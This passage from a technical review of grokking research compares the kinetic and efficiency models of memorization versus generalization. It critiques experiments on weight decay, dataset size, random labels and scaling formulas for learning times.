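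A larger κ makes the split more extreme. Varma and colleagues prove in their Theorem D.4 that for κ below 2, the strengths divide in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At four times D_crit, the generalizing share is 80% with κ = 1, 89% with κ = 1.2 (the value in their simulation), and over 98% with κ = 1.5. When κ is 2 or more, the more efficient solution gets all the strength. At exactly 2, each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the weight decay penalty, so the penalty is lowest when all the strength goes to the solution that adds less per unit. Above 2, each further unit adds less than the one before, which favors concentrating the strength in one solution even more.

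If κ is the number of layers, nearly every network of interest has κ of at least 2, and the theory predicts an all-or-nothing outcome. Even a "one-layer" transformer multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. But the theorem identifies the best solution, which training may not reach. When κ is above 2, the penalty rises infinitely steeply at zero strength, so a network that has only memorized can't lower its total loss by adding a little of the rule, however efficient the rule is. The gradual takeover in the simulation requires κ to be at most 2. The formula can therefore show how a crossover could work, but it does not reliably model a deep network.

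### Predictions

The theory predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. Suppose a network has learned the rule on a large dataset and then trains on a subset smaller than D_crit. Fitting the subset by memorizing takes less weight norm than fitting it with the rule, so with enough further training the network should return to memorizing, and its test accuracy should fall.

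Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability during further training. The theory predicts that test accuracy will drop sharply once the dataset is reduced below about D_crit, even if researchers only remove old examples and add no new ones.

Near D_crit, the two solutions need about the same weight norm, and the theory allows two outcomes. Training may settle on one solution, so that a run either generalizes fully or not at all, or it may settle on a mixture, so that test accuracy rises late and only part of the way. The second outcome is called semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues say their theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, so failing to find it would not have refuted the theory. They did find both effects, but they call D_crit an oversimplified concept because the starting weights and the course of training also affect which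 solutions a network finds.

Their last prediction is that D_crit does not depend on the strength of weight decay. In the worked example, α multiplies both parts of the penalty, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two solutions' strengths. Final accuracy after ungrokking should therefore not depend on the strength of weight decay either. Stronger weight decay does lower the total strength of the two solutions, and it may change how long the transition takes.

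This cancellation requires weight decay to act equally on the weights of both solutions. Nguyen and Reddy made in-context learning fade by penalizing the attention head more than the MLP, which makes copying less efficient relative to memorizing. By contrast, Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh, Chan and others in which in-context learning faded without weight decay and lasted with it. They suggest that the uniform penalty favoured the more efficient solution. These results are compatible if the effect of weight decay depends on which weights it penalizes.

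The cancellation also requires both solutions to fit the training data equally well. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a small model in which they don't. Each input has one weak feature that always reveals the label and d noise features that the model can use to memorize. When there are more training examples than noise features, the model can't fit every label exactly from noise alone, and only the weak feature can remove the remaining error. But because that feature is weak, the model needs large weights to use it.

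In this model, test accuracy depends strongly on the strength of weight decay, λ. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal of 0.01, the formulas imply that the model can reach 95% test accuracy only if λ is below about 0.00017. At λ = 0.001, it never reached that accuracy. D_crit is therefore independent of λ because of the theory's assumptions, and this need not hold for every task on which a network can memorize or generalize.

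### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the efficiency model is that networks also grok without weight decay, as in the million-step division run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. They speculate that something else also favours the generalizing solution, such as implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to reach certain solutions even without an explicit penalty. If the speed of the transition depends on the combined strength of this effect and weight decay, removing weight decay would slow grokking without preventing it.

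Some theory supports this reply. Lyu and Li showed earlier that in networks with the scaling property described above, training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the correct logit's lead relative to the size of the weights, even after the network gets every training answer right. That is close to a preference for efficient solutions, but Varma and colleagues did not test whether this effect is strong enough to explain grokking.

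*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples that this reply does not obviously cover. In one, a small two-layer network was trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The loss was squared error, which gives every output a fixed target, so larger logits don't keep lowering the loss. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose during training.

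Kumar and colleagues argue that the network starts in a "lazy" regime, where it fits the training data through tiny changes to its weights that leave its internal features almost as random as at the start. Only later does it enter a "rich" regime and learn features that suit the task. They agree with Varma and colleagues that there are two kinds of solution and that the network finds the generalizing one later, but they reject the claim that greater efficiency causes the switch.

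The lazy-to-rich account also predicts a range of dataset sizes for grokking. When the target is a quadratic function of m inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of m² examples, while a network that learns features needs roughly m. Between these sizes, a network that starts lazy will first fit the training data in a way that generalizes poorly, and later generalize. In experiments, the network failed to generalize with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without delay with 500.

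Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant; a larger constant makes the network lazier. This also worked on Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay and raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. But with weight decay, that transformer left the lazy regime early and still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues consider the lazy-to-rich transition sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

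These experiments show that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. They are weaker evidence about which solution is more efficient, because comparing efficiency means comparing norms at equal logits, and the networks did not fit their data perfectly during lazy training.

The model of Gning and Dohmatob is a clearer counterexample, because its norms can be calculated. It groks without weight decay. With the settings above, using the informative feature fully takes a squared norm of 200, while the best fit from noise alone takes about 9. The model still learns the rule, because the rule removes error that fitting the noise can't. This resembles the capacity-constrained case of the kinetic model, where examples that the network can't memorize keep the generalizing part learning. Learning also depends on dataset size. In the formulas, the basic time scale for learning the rule is five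 times shorter with 720 examples than with 400, and with fewer examples than noise features the model does not generalize.

Both counterexamples use squared error without weight decay. They contradict a remark in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that, to its authors' knowledge, regression tasks can't produce grokking without weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues did not see grokking without regularization. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to rounding errors. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Without weight decay, the logits grow until the wrong answers' terms are too small to change the softmax sum. With 113 candidates, this happens when the correct logit is about 21 above all the others. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the correct logit gets no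 gradient, and useful learning stops.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, without weight decay. With the usual softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, the network grokked while its weight norm rose substantially. They also found that logits reach the rounding limit earlier on smaller datasets, which are easier to memorize. Without weight decay, a network can therefore need a minimum amount of data to generalize because training on less data breaks down before it learns the rule, even if the rule is more efficient.

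Changing the softmax also changed the loss, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding error. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrected the arithmetic without changing the loss. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy, then fell to 23% when it hit the rounding limit. The corrected version continued to 85%. This is good evidence that rounding error causes some failures to generalize without weight decay.

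Weight decay may help for a reason unrelated to which solution needs less weight norm. Prieto and colleagues found that after a network has fitted its data, much of each update only scales the weights up, without changing any answers. When they removed that part of the update, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 updates, without a memorizing phase. They argue that weight decay works mainly by limiting this scaling. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the norm at different fixed values throughout training changed when networks grokked, but that there was no single value the norm had to reach.

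These results rule out the efficiency model as a general explanation of grokking, but not for networks trained with weight decay, which is where Varma and colleagues apply it. None of the alternatives was designed to predict ungrokking, so the experiments on shrinking datasets test the efficiency model better than the existence of grokking does.

### Where the two theories disagree

The kinetic and efficiency models make opposite predictions when the rule needs less weight norm than memorizing but is slower to learn. If the network has room to memorize everything, the kinetic model predicts that it will memorize and stop, because no error remains to learn from, while the efficiency model predicts grokking. If the rule is faster to learn but needs more weight norm, the efficiency model predicts that the network will generalize first and memorize later, while the basic kinetic model predicts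 that it will keep the rule.

| | Kinetic model | Efficiency model |
|---|---|---|
| First solution learned | The faster one: memorizing below K*, generalizing above it | No prediction; grokking requires that memorizing is faster |
| Final solution | Usually the first one learned, because it leaves little error for the other to learn from | The one that needs less weight norm: memorizing below D_crit, generalizing above it, possibly a mixture nearby |
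| Effect of weight decay | Not needed for the threshold; a heavier penalty on the attention head can make copying fade or prevent it | Some weight decay, or a similar preference for small weights, is needed; its strength can change the timing but not D_crit |

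## Experiments that measure memorization and generalization separately

Both theories compare the training time or weight norm that the memorizing and generalizing solutions require. These quantities can't be measured separately for each solution in an ordinary training run, because the network usually contains some of both. Researchers therefore train networks that can contain only one of the two solutions.

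To isolate memorization, researchers give the training examples random labels. No rule connects these labels to the inputs, so the network has to store them. To isolate generalization, they train the network on a large part of a structured dataset, such as an addition table, until it relies almost entirely on the rule behind the data.

In an early comparison of this kind, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*) counted the epochs that image classifiers took to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding examples lengthened training in every case, but by much more when random noise replaced the images. After one epoch of training on real images with random labels, some images were consistently easier to fit than chance would explain, so the networks were still using resemblances between images. When the images were random noise, the differences were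 no larger than chance would explain.

### Weight norm at different dataset sizes

Varma and colleagues used this method to test whether the memorizing solution needs more weight norm as D grows while the generalizing solution does not. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained the memorizing networks on completely random labels and assumed that all the final weight norm served to memorize. They trained the generalizing networks on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the rotations accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

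To measure that share, they ran each network on all 12,769 pairs and recorded the 113 logits for each pair, about 1.44 million numbers per network. If a network used only rotations, its logits would be a weighted sum of 56 fixed patterns, one for each possible frequency. They projected the logits onto these patterns to find the part that the rule could have produced.

The projection is less reliable in a network that contains both solutions. Both raise the correct logit on training examples, so the projection includes some of the memorizing solution's contribution in the rule's share. In some mixed networks, the remainder attributed to memorization had large negative logits for correct training answers, even though a solution that fits the training data should raise those logits. This is a good reason to measure efficiency in networks that contain only one solution.

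The researchers varied the dataset size D, the random seed and the strength of weight decay. They sorted the runs into six bands by the size of the correct logit and plotted weight norm against D within each band. Weight norm rose with D for the random-label networks and stayed flat for the generalizing ones, as the efficiency model predicts.

Results varied widely between seeds. Among the generalizing networks, larger weight norms visibly went with larger logits only in runs with the same seed and dataset size, although scaling up a network's weights should scale up its logits. The memorizing networks varied even more. The measurements therefore support the two trends but don't give a precise value for D_crit.

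They also include only generalizing networks trained on large datasets, so the claim that the curve stays flat down to D_crit is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Random labels slightly exaggerate what memorization requires, because 60 + 70 and 70 + 60 usually get different labels. In a training set with correct labels that covers 30% of the table, a network that treats mirrored pairs alike has about 15% fewer answers to store, and this reduction shrinks with smaller training sets.

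### How long memorizing takes

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the learning times of memorization and generalization separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime p, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b and reduced modulo p. There are p(p − 1) problems, since b can't be zero, and the networks trained on half of them. The main experiments used ten primes between 97 and 139, so the training set size D ranged from 4,656 to 9,591, with ten seeds for each network size.

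T_gen was the first epoch with 99% accuracy on held-out division problems. T_mem was the first epoch with 99% training accuracy on a separate dataset of the same size, in which both inputs and labels were random. Runs lasted at most 5,000 epochs, and the averages exclude those that didn't reach the 99% threshold.

Song and Ye measured dataset size and network capacity in bits so that they could compare the two. A label drawn at random from V possibilities carries log₂V bits, and V is p + 2 because the network's vocabulary also includes a division sign and an equals sign. They estimated capacity by training small networks on random datasets of increasing size and recording the most information each network could store. Capacity grew by 0.785 bits per parameter, within the range of 0.5 to 1 that Nguyen and colleagues found for random sequences. The networks tested had at most about 21,000 parameters,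 so applying this figure to larger networks is an extrapolation.

The fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill is then

f = D log₂V / (0.785 × number of parameters)

When Song and Ye plotted T_mem against f, the results for all their datasets fell roughly on one curve:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f)

A network with 200,000 parameters can store about 157,000 bits. With modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 examples containing about 43,300 bits, so f is about 0.28 and T_mem is about 260 epochs. With modulus 139, it has 9,591 examples containing 68,500 bits, so f is about 0.44 and T_mem is about 1,530 epochs. About 50% more examples therefore take almost six times as many epochs to memorize, and almost nine times as many updates.

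The formula covers values of f from 0.018 to 0.51 but is doubtful near the top of that range, where many runs reached the 5,000-epoch limit. Song and Ye later trained a few networks for up to 30,000 epochs. At f = 0.49, the two seeds took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times what the formula predicts. At f = 0.56 and 0.60, no run finished. In similar tests at f = 0.04 and 0.38, the formula was within about 6% of the average time. Leaving out unfinished runs therefore seems to hide how steeply memorization time rises as a dataset fills more of the network.

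The numbers also depend on how training accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured it during training, while dropout was switching off some units at random. When they measured it with dropout off, networks trained on random labels reached 99% accuracy two to fourteen times sooner, and the difference was largest in narrow networks.

### Where the two times cross

Larger networks learned the division rule faster too, but the gain was smaller. The fitted formula is

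T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × (number of parameters)^(−1.11)

For a network with 200,000 parameters, this gives about 124 epochs with modulus 113 and 113 epochs with modulus 139. The larger dataset (modulus 139) makes memorizing much slower and learning the rule slightly faster.

In small networks, T_gen was shorter than T_mem. As the networks grew, T_mem fell faster than T_gen until the two crossed. If learning speed decides which solution comes first, networks smaller than the crossing point should generalize without delay, and larger ones should memorize first and grok. Song and Ye looked for the onset of consistent grokking, which they defined as the smallest network in which all ten seeds reached 99% training accuracy before they reached 98% held-out accuracy.

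The onset followed the crossing closely across the ten primes, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But it came earlier than the crossing, typically in networks with 32% fewer parameters. In a smaller experiment on modular addition, the onset was about 59% below the crossing. Song and Ye have no explanation for the offset, and it changes with the thresholds, so the crossing predicts shifts in the onset better than its exact position.

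Storage capacity predicts the onset less well. By the estimate above, about 55,000 parameters are enough to store the training labels for modulus 113, but networks with more parameters than that still generalized without delay. The number of bits to store grows roughly as p^2.2, while the network size at the onset grew as p^3.1. Since D is roughly proportional to p², doubling the parameters should raise the largest dataset on which a network still memorizes first by only about 55%.

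This evidence for the kinetic model has two weaknesses. T_gen and the grokking delay are both measured from the same held-out accuracy curve, which accounts for some of their correlation. The delays near the onset were also short. With modulus 113, networks of about 138,000 parameters counted as grokking because every seed had a delay, but the shortest was two epochs, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw delays of thousands of epochs. The experiments locate the boundary between immediate and delayed generalization but provide little evidence about what determines a long delay.

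### A modulus too large for grokking

The fitted formulas imply that with enough data, no network will consistently memorize before generalizing, whatever its size. As a network grows, f approaches zero and T_mem levels off at a few epochs, while T_gen keeps falling. A larger modulus means more data, so T_mem drops only in larger networks, where T_gen is already short. Beyond some modulus, T_mem never drops below T_gen at any network size.

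Song and Ye put this limit at a modulus of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. They then trained networks on larger primes. No network size they tried grokked in all ten seeds at 193, 197 or 199. The tests at 197 covered networks from 110,000 to 10 million parameters. But there were five exceptions between the predicted limit and 193, three at modulus 173 and one each at 181 and 191.

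The exact figure of 168 deserves little weight. To calculate it, Song and Ye refitted T_mem using only runs with f above 0.22 and got 2.94 × e^(15.5f). The predicted curves last touch at f = 0.07, well below that range, where the new formula gives about 9 epochs and the earlier one about 27. The earlier formula would lower the limit to about 117, but consistent grokking occurred at every prime they tested up to 139.

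Delayed generalization also did not vanish completely. At modulus 197, one network size still had a delay in eight of ten seeds, though of only one or two epochs. The averages of T_mem and T_gen that Song and Ye measured directly at 197 also crossed, although the formulas predict no crossing there. The prediction is therefore right that consistent grokking becomes rarer as the tables grow, but it does not establish a sharp limit.

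A more direct test of dataset size kept the modulus at 197 and reduced the fraction of the table used for training. Consistent grokking returned at 40%, 30% and 25%, now with five seeds per size. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table and 110,000 with 25%. With less training data, smaller networks could memorize before they learned the rule, as the kinetic model predicts.

### Why the formulas for memorization time differ

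Other experiments with random labels produced quite different formulas. *Memorization in image classification* covers convolutional networks, a standard type for images, trained on up to 50,000 small photographs. Nguyen and Reddy found that memorization time grew as K^0.7.

| | Network | What counts as memorization time | Formula | Passes per example when the dataset doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
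| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers | Epochs to 99% training accuracy | 12.07 × e^(11.11f) | About 9 times as many between f = 0.2 and 0.4 |
| *Memorization in image classification* | Convolutional networks | Epochs to 95% training accuracy | 34.7 + b/D, with b about 75,000 | Fewer, levelling off near 35 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | MLP | Average remaining error, added up over training | Proportional to K^0.7 | About 19% fewer |

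Some of the disagreement comes from using different units. If training time is counted in updates at a fixed batch size, the formula for photographs becomes a constant plus a term proportional to D. Sixteen times as many photographs then take about ten times as many updates. A power law fitted to this curve would have an exponent near 0.6 for the smallest datasets and nearly 1 for the largest. Nguyen and Reddy's exponent of 0.7 could come from the middle of a similar curve, and the linear law for diffusion models resembles its upper end. But changing units can't reconcile these results with Song and Ye's, in which each example needs more passes as the dataset grows.

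The amount of spare capacity probably matters more. When f is close to zero, e^(11.11f) is close to 1, so the number of epochs hardly changes and the number of updates grows in proportion to D. The exponential and linear formulas therefore nearly agree for networks with ample spare capacity. However, at 0.785 bits per parameter, Nguyen and Reddy's largest dataset would have filled roughly 10 to 20% of their MLP. Song and Ye's formula would then predict three to ten times as many passes per example as in a nearly empty network, but Nguyen and Reddy saw fewer.

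Some of the remaining difference may come from the training settings. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, which both make it harder for a network to keep stored answers, whereas Nguyen and Reddy used almost no weight decay. A threshold of 99% also makes the result depend on the last few difficult examples, which barely affect an average error.

Batch size clearly affects memorization time. In a separate analysis, Song and Ye replaced batches of 512 with the whole training set, and the number multiplying f in the exponent fell from 17.6 to 7.2. By those fits, raising f from 0.28 to 0.44 multiplies memorization time by about 17 with the small batches and by about 3 with the full set. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) also reports that batch size changed the time to convergence. For convolutional networks trained on random images, however, larger batches made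 memorizing harder. When batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, the networks failed to memorize the larger datasets within 100 epochs.

Architecture may also matter, but these studies changed it together with the data, the threshold and the training settings. None of the formulas is safe to apply to another set-up.

### What random labels leave out

A network trained on random labels has no rule to learn, so experiments on it can't measure how learning a rule affects memorization. In ordinary training, the memorizing and generalizing solutions share the same weights and loss, so each can slow or help the other.

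Networks trained on a mixture of correct and random labels show part of how memorization and generalization interact. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports on MLPs trained with different proportions of noisy labels. With 20% noise, test accuracy peaked at 97.3% after about 6 epochs. The networks had memorized half of the noisy labels by epoch 18 and 90% by epoch 44, and test accuracy fell to 85.5% by the end of training. They learned the general pattern first, and memorizing the noisy labels then reduced their accuracy on new examples. Training only on random labels would not show this order or the drop in accuracy.

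Learning the rule first may also make a network slower to memorize. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) conjectures that networks with high accuracy on clean test data take longer to fit a new set of random labels. If so, a T_mem measured from random starting weights underestimates how long a network that has already learned part of a rule takes to memorize.

The measurements of T_gen have a similar problem, as Song and Ye acknowledge, because their networks could memorize division problems while learning the rule. In one run with modulus 113, they tracked the patterns that the finished network used for division, which are counterparts of the rotations used for addition. By epoch 40, these patterns were on average more than twice as strong as they would have been if all possible patterns were equally strong. Training accuracy reached 99% only at epoch 55, and held-out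 accuracy at epoch 95, so the network was building the rule before it had fitted its training data. According to the formula for random data, the same network would take about 36 epochs to memorize a dataset of this size, so even the time to fit the training set can differ from T_mem when there is a rule to learn.

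## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

In both theories, the generalizing solution does not depend on dataset size. In the kinetic model, extra item-label pairs slow memorizing but not learning to copy, and in the efficiency model, the rule needs the same weight norm at any D. But a network has to find the rule from its training examples, so T_gen may still depend on how many there are. Researchers test this by training the same network on datasets of different sizes. T_gen falls steeply as D grows on modular addition, but on some other tasks it falls and then rises again.

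### Modular addition and written reviews

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 and found that larger datasets cut the time to full generalization from about 3,500 steps, at the smallest size that allowed it, to about 500. The networks fitted their training data within about 500 steps at every size, so with enough examples they generalized almost as soon as they fitted the data. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%.

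The delay disappeared because the networks learned the rule faster, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues. The kinetic model does not include this speedup.

A falling T_gen is easier to reconcile with the efficiency model, which specifies how much weight norm the rule needs but not how long a network takes to find it. As D grows, memorizing needs more norm and the rule's advantage increases, so the network could plausibly switch from memorizing to the rule faster. But the theory gives no formula for this speedup, so the size of the drop in T_gen doesn't test the theory.

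The team also trained one-layer transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative. For IMDB film reviews, they multiplied the starting weights by ten and used a weak weight decay of 0.01, because both choices make grokking more likely. Test accuracy stayed near 50% long after the network had fitted its training data, then jumped to about 87% after roughly 350,000 steps.

When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of film reviews, networks trained on small sets reached a final accuracy of about 67%, and those trained on larger sets reached about 80%. The number of steps needed to generalize rose with the size of the training set up to a critical size, then stayed near 400,000, while memorizing took longer with every increase in data. The plateau may come from the enlarged starting weights. At their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone takes about 230,000 updates to shrink a weight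 tenfold, regardless of the number of reviews.

The Yelp dataset has about 352,000 training reviews. When the network trained on 10% of them, it generalized clearly later than it memorized, but with larger fractions it did both together. The number of steps needed to generalize first rose and then fell as the fraction grew. Cutting the data to a tenth lowered final performance by only about 5%, so there was no sharp threshold like the one in modular addition. A likely reason is that single words are good clues to whether a review is positive, so a classifier can be partly right.

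Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest training dataset with which test accuracy reaches a chosen level. Their definition doesn't involve weight norm, so their critical size may differ from D_crit.

### A sweep over 384 configurations

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) is the largest attempt to find a formula for T_grok. Kataria trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The experiments combined three widths H, four training fractions D, four learning rates η and four strengths of weight decay λ, for 384 configurations over the two tasks. Every update used the whole training set, and runs stopped after 150,000 steps.

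Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within the limit, and Kataria counted these as grokked. The best-fitting power law for them is

T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

with R² = 0.73, meaning that it accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of T_grok.

| Setting | Values tested | Exponent and standard error | Predicted drop in T_grok from lowest to highest value |
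|---|---|---|---|
| Width H | 128 to 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.5-fold |
| Training fraction D | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 11-fold |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 5.5-fold |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 9-fold |

Doubling the training fraction makes generalization about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times faster. Kataria concludes that data matter far more than network size. That conclusion is fair for equal percentage changes, but over the ranges tested, weight decay mattered nearly as much as data. Its rank correlation with T_grok was stronger, at −0.52 compared with −0.41 for the training fraction.

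The data exponent is fairly stable. It was −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it changed only from −2.15 to −1.88 as the accuracy threshold rose from 85% to 99%. Kataria also refitted an extended formula with one training fraction left out and used it to predict the missing runs. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5.

That extended formula adds interactions between pairs of settings and a term for the task, which raises R² to 0.82. The interaction between D and λ (+0.38) means that extra data help less when weight decay is strong. Kataria's descriptions of the other three significant interactions don't match their signs. For example, the interaction between D and η (+0.50) means that a higher learning rate helps less when data are plentiful, but Kataria says it helps more. The interactions are therefore a poor basis for conclusions until someone checks them.

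Kataria ran most configurations with a single random seed, but repeated ten of them with five seeds each and reports that T_grok typically varied by 8% around its mean, and by 18% at most. But the accompanying table includes a configuration with a variation of 68%, in which one of the five seeds never generalized. That configuration used nearly all the data and strong weight decay, so it wasn't close to the edge of the region where networks generalize.

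Kataria also used "grokked" loosely, for any run that passed the test threshold, even if the delay was negligible. In a sample of 20 runs chosen to cover fast, medium and slow generalization, six had no substantial delay. The formula therefore does not distinguish immediate from delayed generalization.

### Why the power law fails at small D

A power law gives a finite generalization time, T_gen, for every dataset size D above zero, so it can't describe a threshold below which a network never generalizes. As D falls toward such a threshold, T_gen has to rise faster than any fixed power of D. Kataria's smallest training fraction was 0.3, which leaves out most of this region.

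In earlier experiments, the time to generalize grew much faster than Kataria's formula predicts as the training fraction shrank. By the formula, reducing the fraction from 30% to 25% should make generalization take 1.5 times as long. In the permutation experiment of Power and colleagues, it took five to eight times as long, which corresponds to an exponent between −9 and −11. The gap is even larger at 12%, where the formula predicts that generalization takes 6.5 times as long as at 30%. On addition modulo 113, the network of Nanda and colleagues generalized after about 10,000 epochs with 30% of the table, while the hand-picked run by Varma and colleagues took 18 million epochs with 12%.

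In a formula such as T_gen ∝ (D − D_min)^(−b), T_gen would become infinite at a minimum dataset size D_min. Four training fractions are too few to distinguish this formula from a plain power law.

The exponent also holds only for a fixed table. Song and Ye always trained on half of the table and varied the modulus. Between moduli 97 and 139, the number of examples roughly doubled, but their formula for T_gen gives only about 15% fewer epochs. In Kataria's networks, doubling the training fraction cut T_grok to a quarter. The networks and training settings differ, but the contrast suggests that the share of the table used for training matters more than the number of examples.

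### "Never" and "not yet"

A run that stops before generalizing shows only that T_gen is longer than the time limit. Because T_gen rises steeply as D shrinks, runs below some dataset size don't generalize within the limit. That size looks like a threshold, but a longer limit would lower it.

A limit on training time distorts the apparent threshold less when the time to generalize, T_gen, falls more steeply with dataset size D. If T_gen scales as D^(−2), a limit four times longer halves the apparent threshold. If it scales as D^(−10), the same extension lowers the threshold by only 13%. A threshold from a limited run can therefore be a useful estimate where the curve is steep, but it doesn't prove that smaller datasets never lead to generalization.

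Kataria's conclusion about weight decay has this problem. Kataria writes that when λ is below about 1, generalization is suppressed no matter how long training lasts. But no run lasted longer than 150,000 steps, and many networks generalized even at λ = 0.1. In one configuration with that λ, all five seeds generalized, after about 13,000 steps on average. The power law predicts that a network needing 40,000 steps at λ = 1 would need about 175,000 at λ = 0.1, which is past the limit, so a gradual slowdown can look like a sharp boundary.

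The limit also affects average times. Suppose five seeds would generalize after 50,000, 80,000, 120,000, 200,000 and 400,000 steps. With a limit of 150,000, the average of the finished runs is 83,000, while the true average is 170,000. As with Song and Ye's memorization times, the average understates the slowdown, which here makes the fitted exponent too shallow. Statisticians call the unfinished runs censored, and have methods that use the fact that their times exceed the limit. Kataria also fitted a model of this type to all 356 runs. Every effect had the same direction in this model, but Kataria doesn't report its exponents.

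In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on modular addition for many prime moduli, with 50 seeds for each combination of modulus and training fraction. They measured how much of the variation in a network's internal activity fell along its five strongest directions, since a network that has learned the rule concentrates its activity in a few directions. The change in this concentration became sharper as the modulus grew. Using a statistical test from physics, they located the change at nearly the same training fraction for all moduli, which they estimated as 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in a finer one with moduli up to 397.

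This is good evidence of a sharp change under those training conditions. But every run ended after 40,000 updates of 512 examples, so a network trained on 40% of the table made about 2,300 passes through its data for modulus 149 and only about 325 for modulus 397. Other networks have generalized on addition modulo 113 from much smaller fractions, including 16% in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The value of 0.4 therefore depends at least partly on the training set-up.

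### When more data slow learning down

Beyond the minimum size, extra data might be expected to speed up learning or at least do no harm. On the sequence-alignment task of So and colleagues, they slow it down when learning time is counted in updates, though not in epochs. The network receives two sequences of five letters, each A, C, G or T, and has to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores by the Needleman-Wunsch method, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. Each inner entry is the largest of three numbers:

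- the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right. The training sets contained between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of sequences.

Learning was fastest at an intermediate dataset size. Above that size, the network fitted its training data and generalized at almost the same time, but both took longer as the dataset grew. The pattern held for networks with three to eight layers, for batches of 80 to 320 examples, and when the researchers scored single entries instead of whole tables. It was less clear without weight decay, and fewer of those runs reached high accuracy.

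On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, T_gen fell as the dataset grew and then levelled off. The type of calculation doesn't fully explain the difference, because the network also took longer to generalize on multiplication at large D when it had to write out its intermediate steps.

### Measuring memorization beside the rule

So and colleagues added a random suffix to each table to measure memorization and rule learning in the same network. The suffix was four random bits, fixed for each training example. Nothing in the input predicted these bits, so the network had to memorize them, but it could produce the table either by memorizing or by applying the rule. Memorization and rule learning could therefore interact, unlike in separate experiments with random labels.

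With small datasets, the network learned the tables and the suffixes at a similar pace, and its accuracy on new tables stayed low. This suggests that it was memorizing both. With larger datasets, it learned the long tables before the short suffixes. Early in training, its accuracy on new tables was close to its training accuracy on tables minus its training accuracy on suffixes. If the network got 50% of the training tables right but only 20% of the suffixes, it would get about 30% of new tables right.

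This is what would happen if the network memorized some examples and used a partial rule for others. That explanation also fits the finding that, around the dataset size where generalization began, adding data made the network fit its training set in fewer updates. A partial rule leaves fewer answers to memorize. The comparison is only a rough guide, since a four-bit suffix may be easier or harder to memorize than the part of a table that the rule doesn't yet explain.

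Memorizing the suffixes took longer on larger datasets, as the kinetic model assumes. If the network also has to memorize whatever its partial rule gets wrong, a larger dataset gives it more to memorize. But this doesn't explain why multiplication levelled off.

### Chance patterns in small samples

So and colleagues looked for another cause in cellular automata. These are rows of zeros and ones in which each new cell depends on the old values of that cell and its two neighbours. The network received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. The researchers compared three rules:

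- In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ.
- In Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three old cells are 1.
- Rule 110 is less symmetrical, and five of the eight possible combinations produce a 1.

For Rule 110, learning time soon levelled off as the dataset grew. For Rule 90, networks first showed delayed generalization and then a slowdown at large D, as in the Needleman-Wunsch task. Networks rarely learned Rule 150 within the limit.

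The three rules differ in how much a network can predict before it knows the whole rule. With Rule 110, always guessing 1 already beats chance, and looking at a single old cell helps further. With Rule 90, both neighbours determine the new cell, and knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. With Rule 150, knowing two of the three old cells doesn't help without the third.

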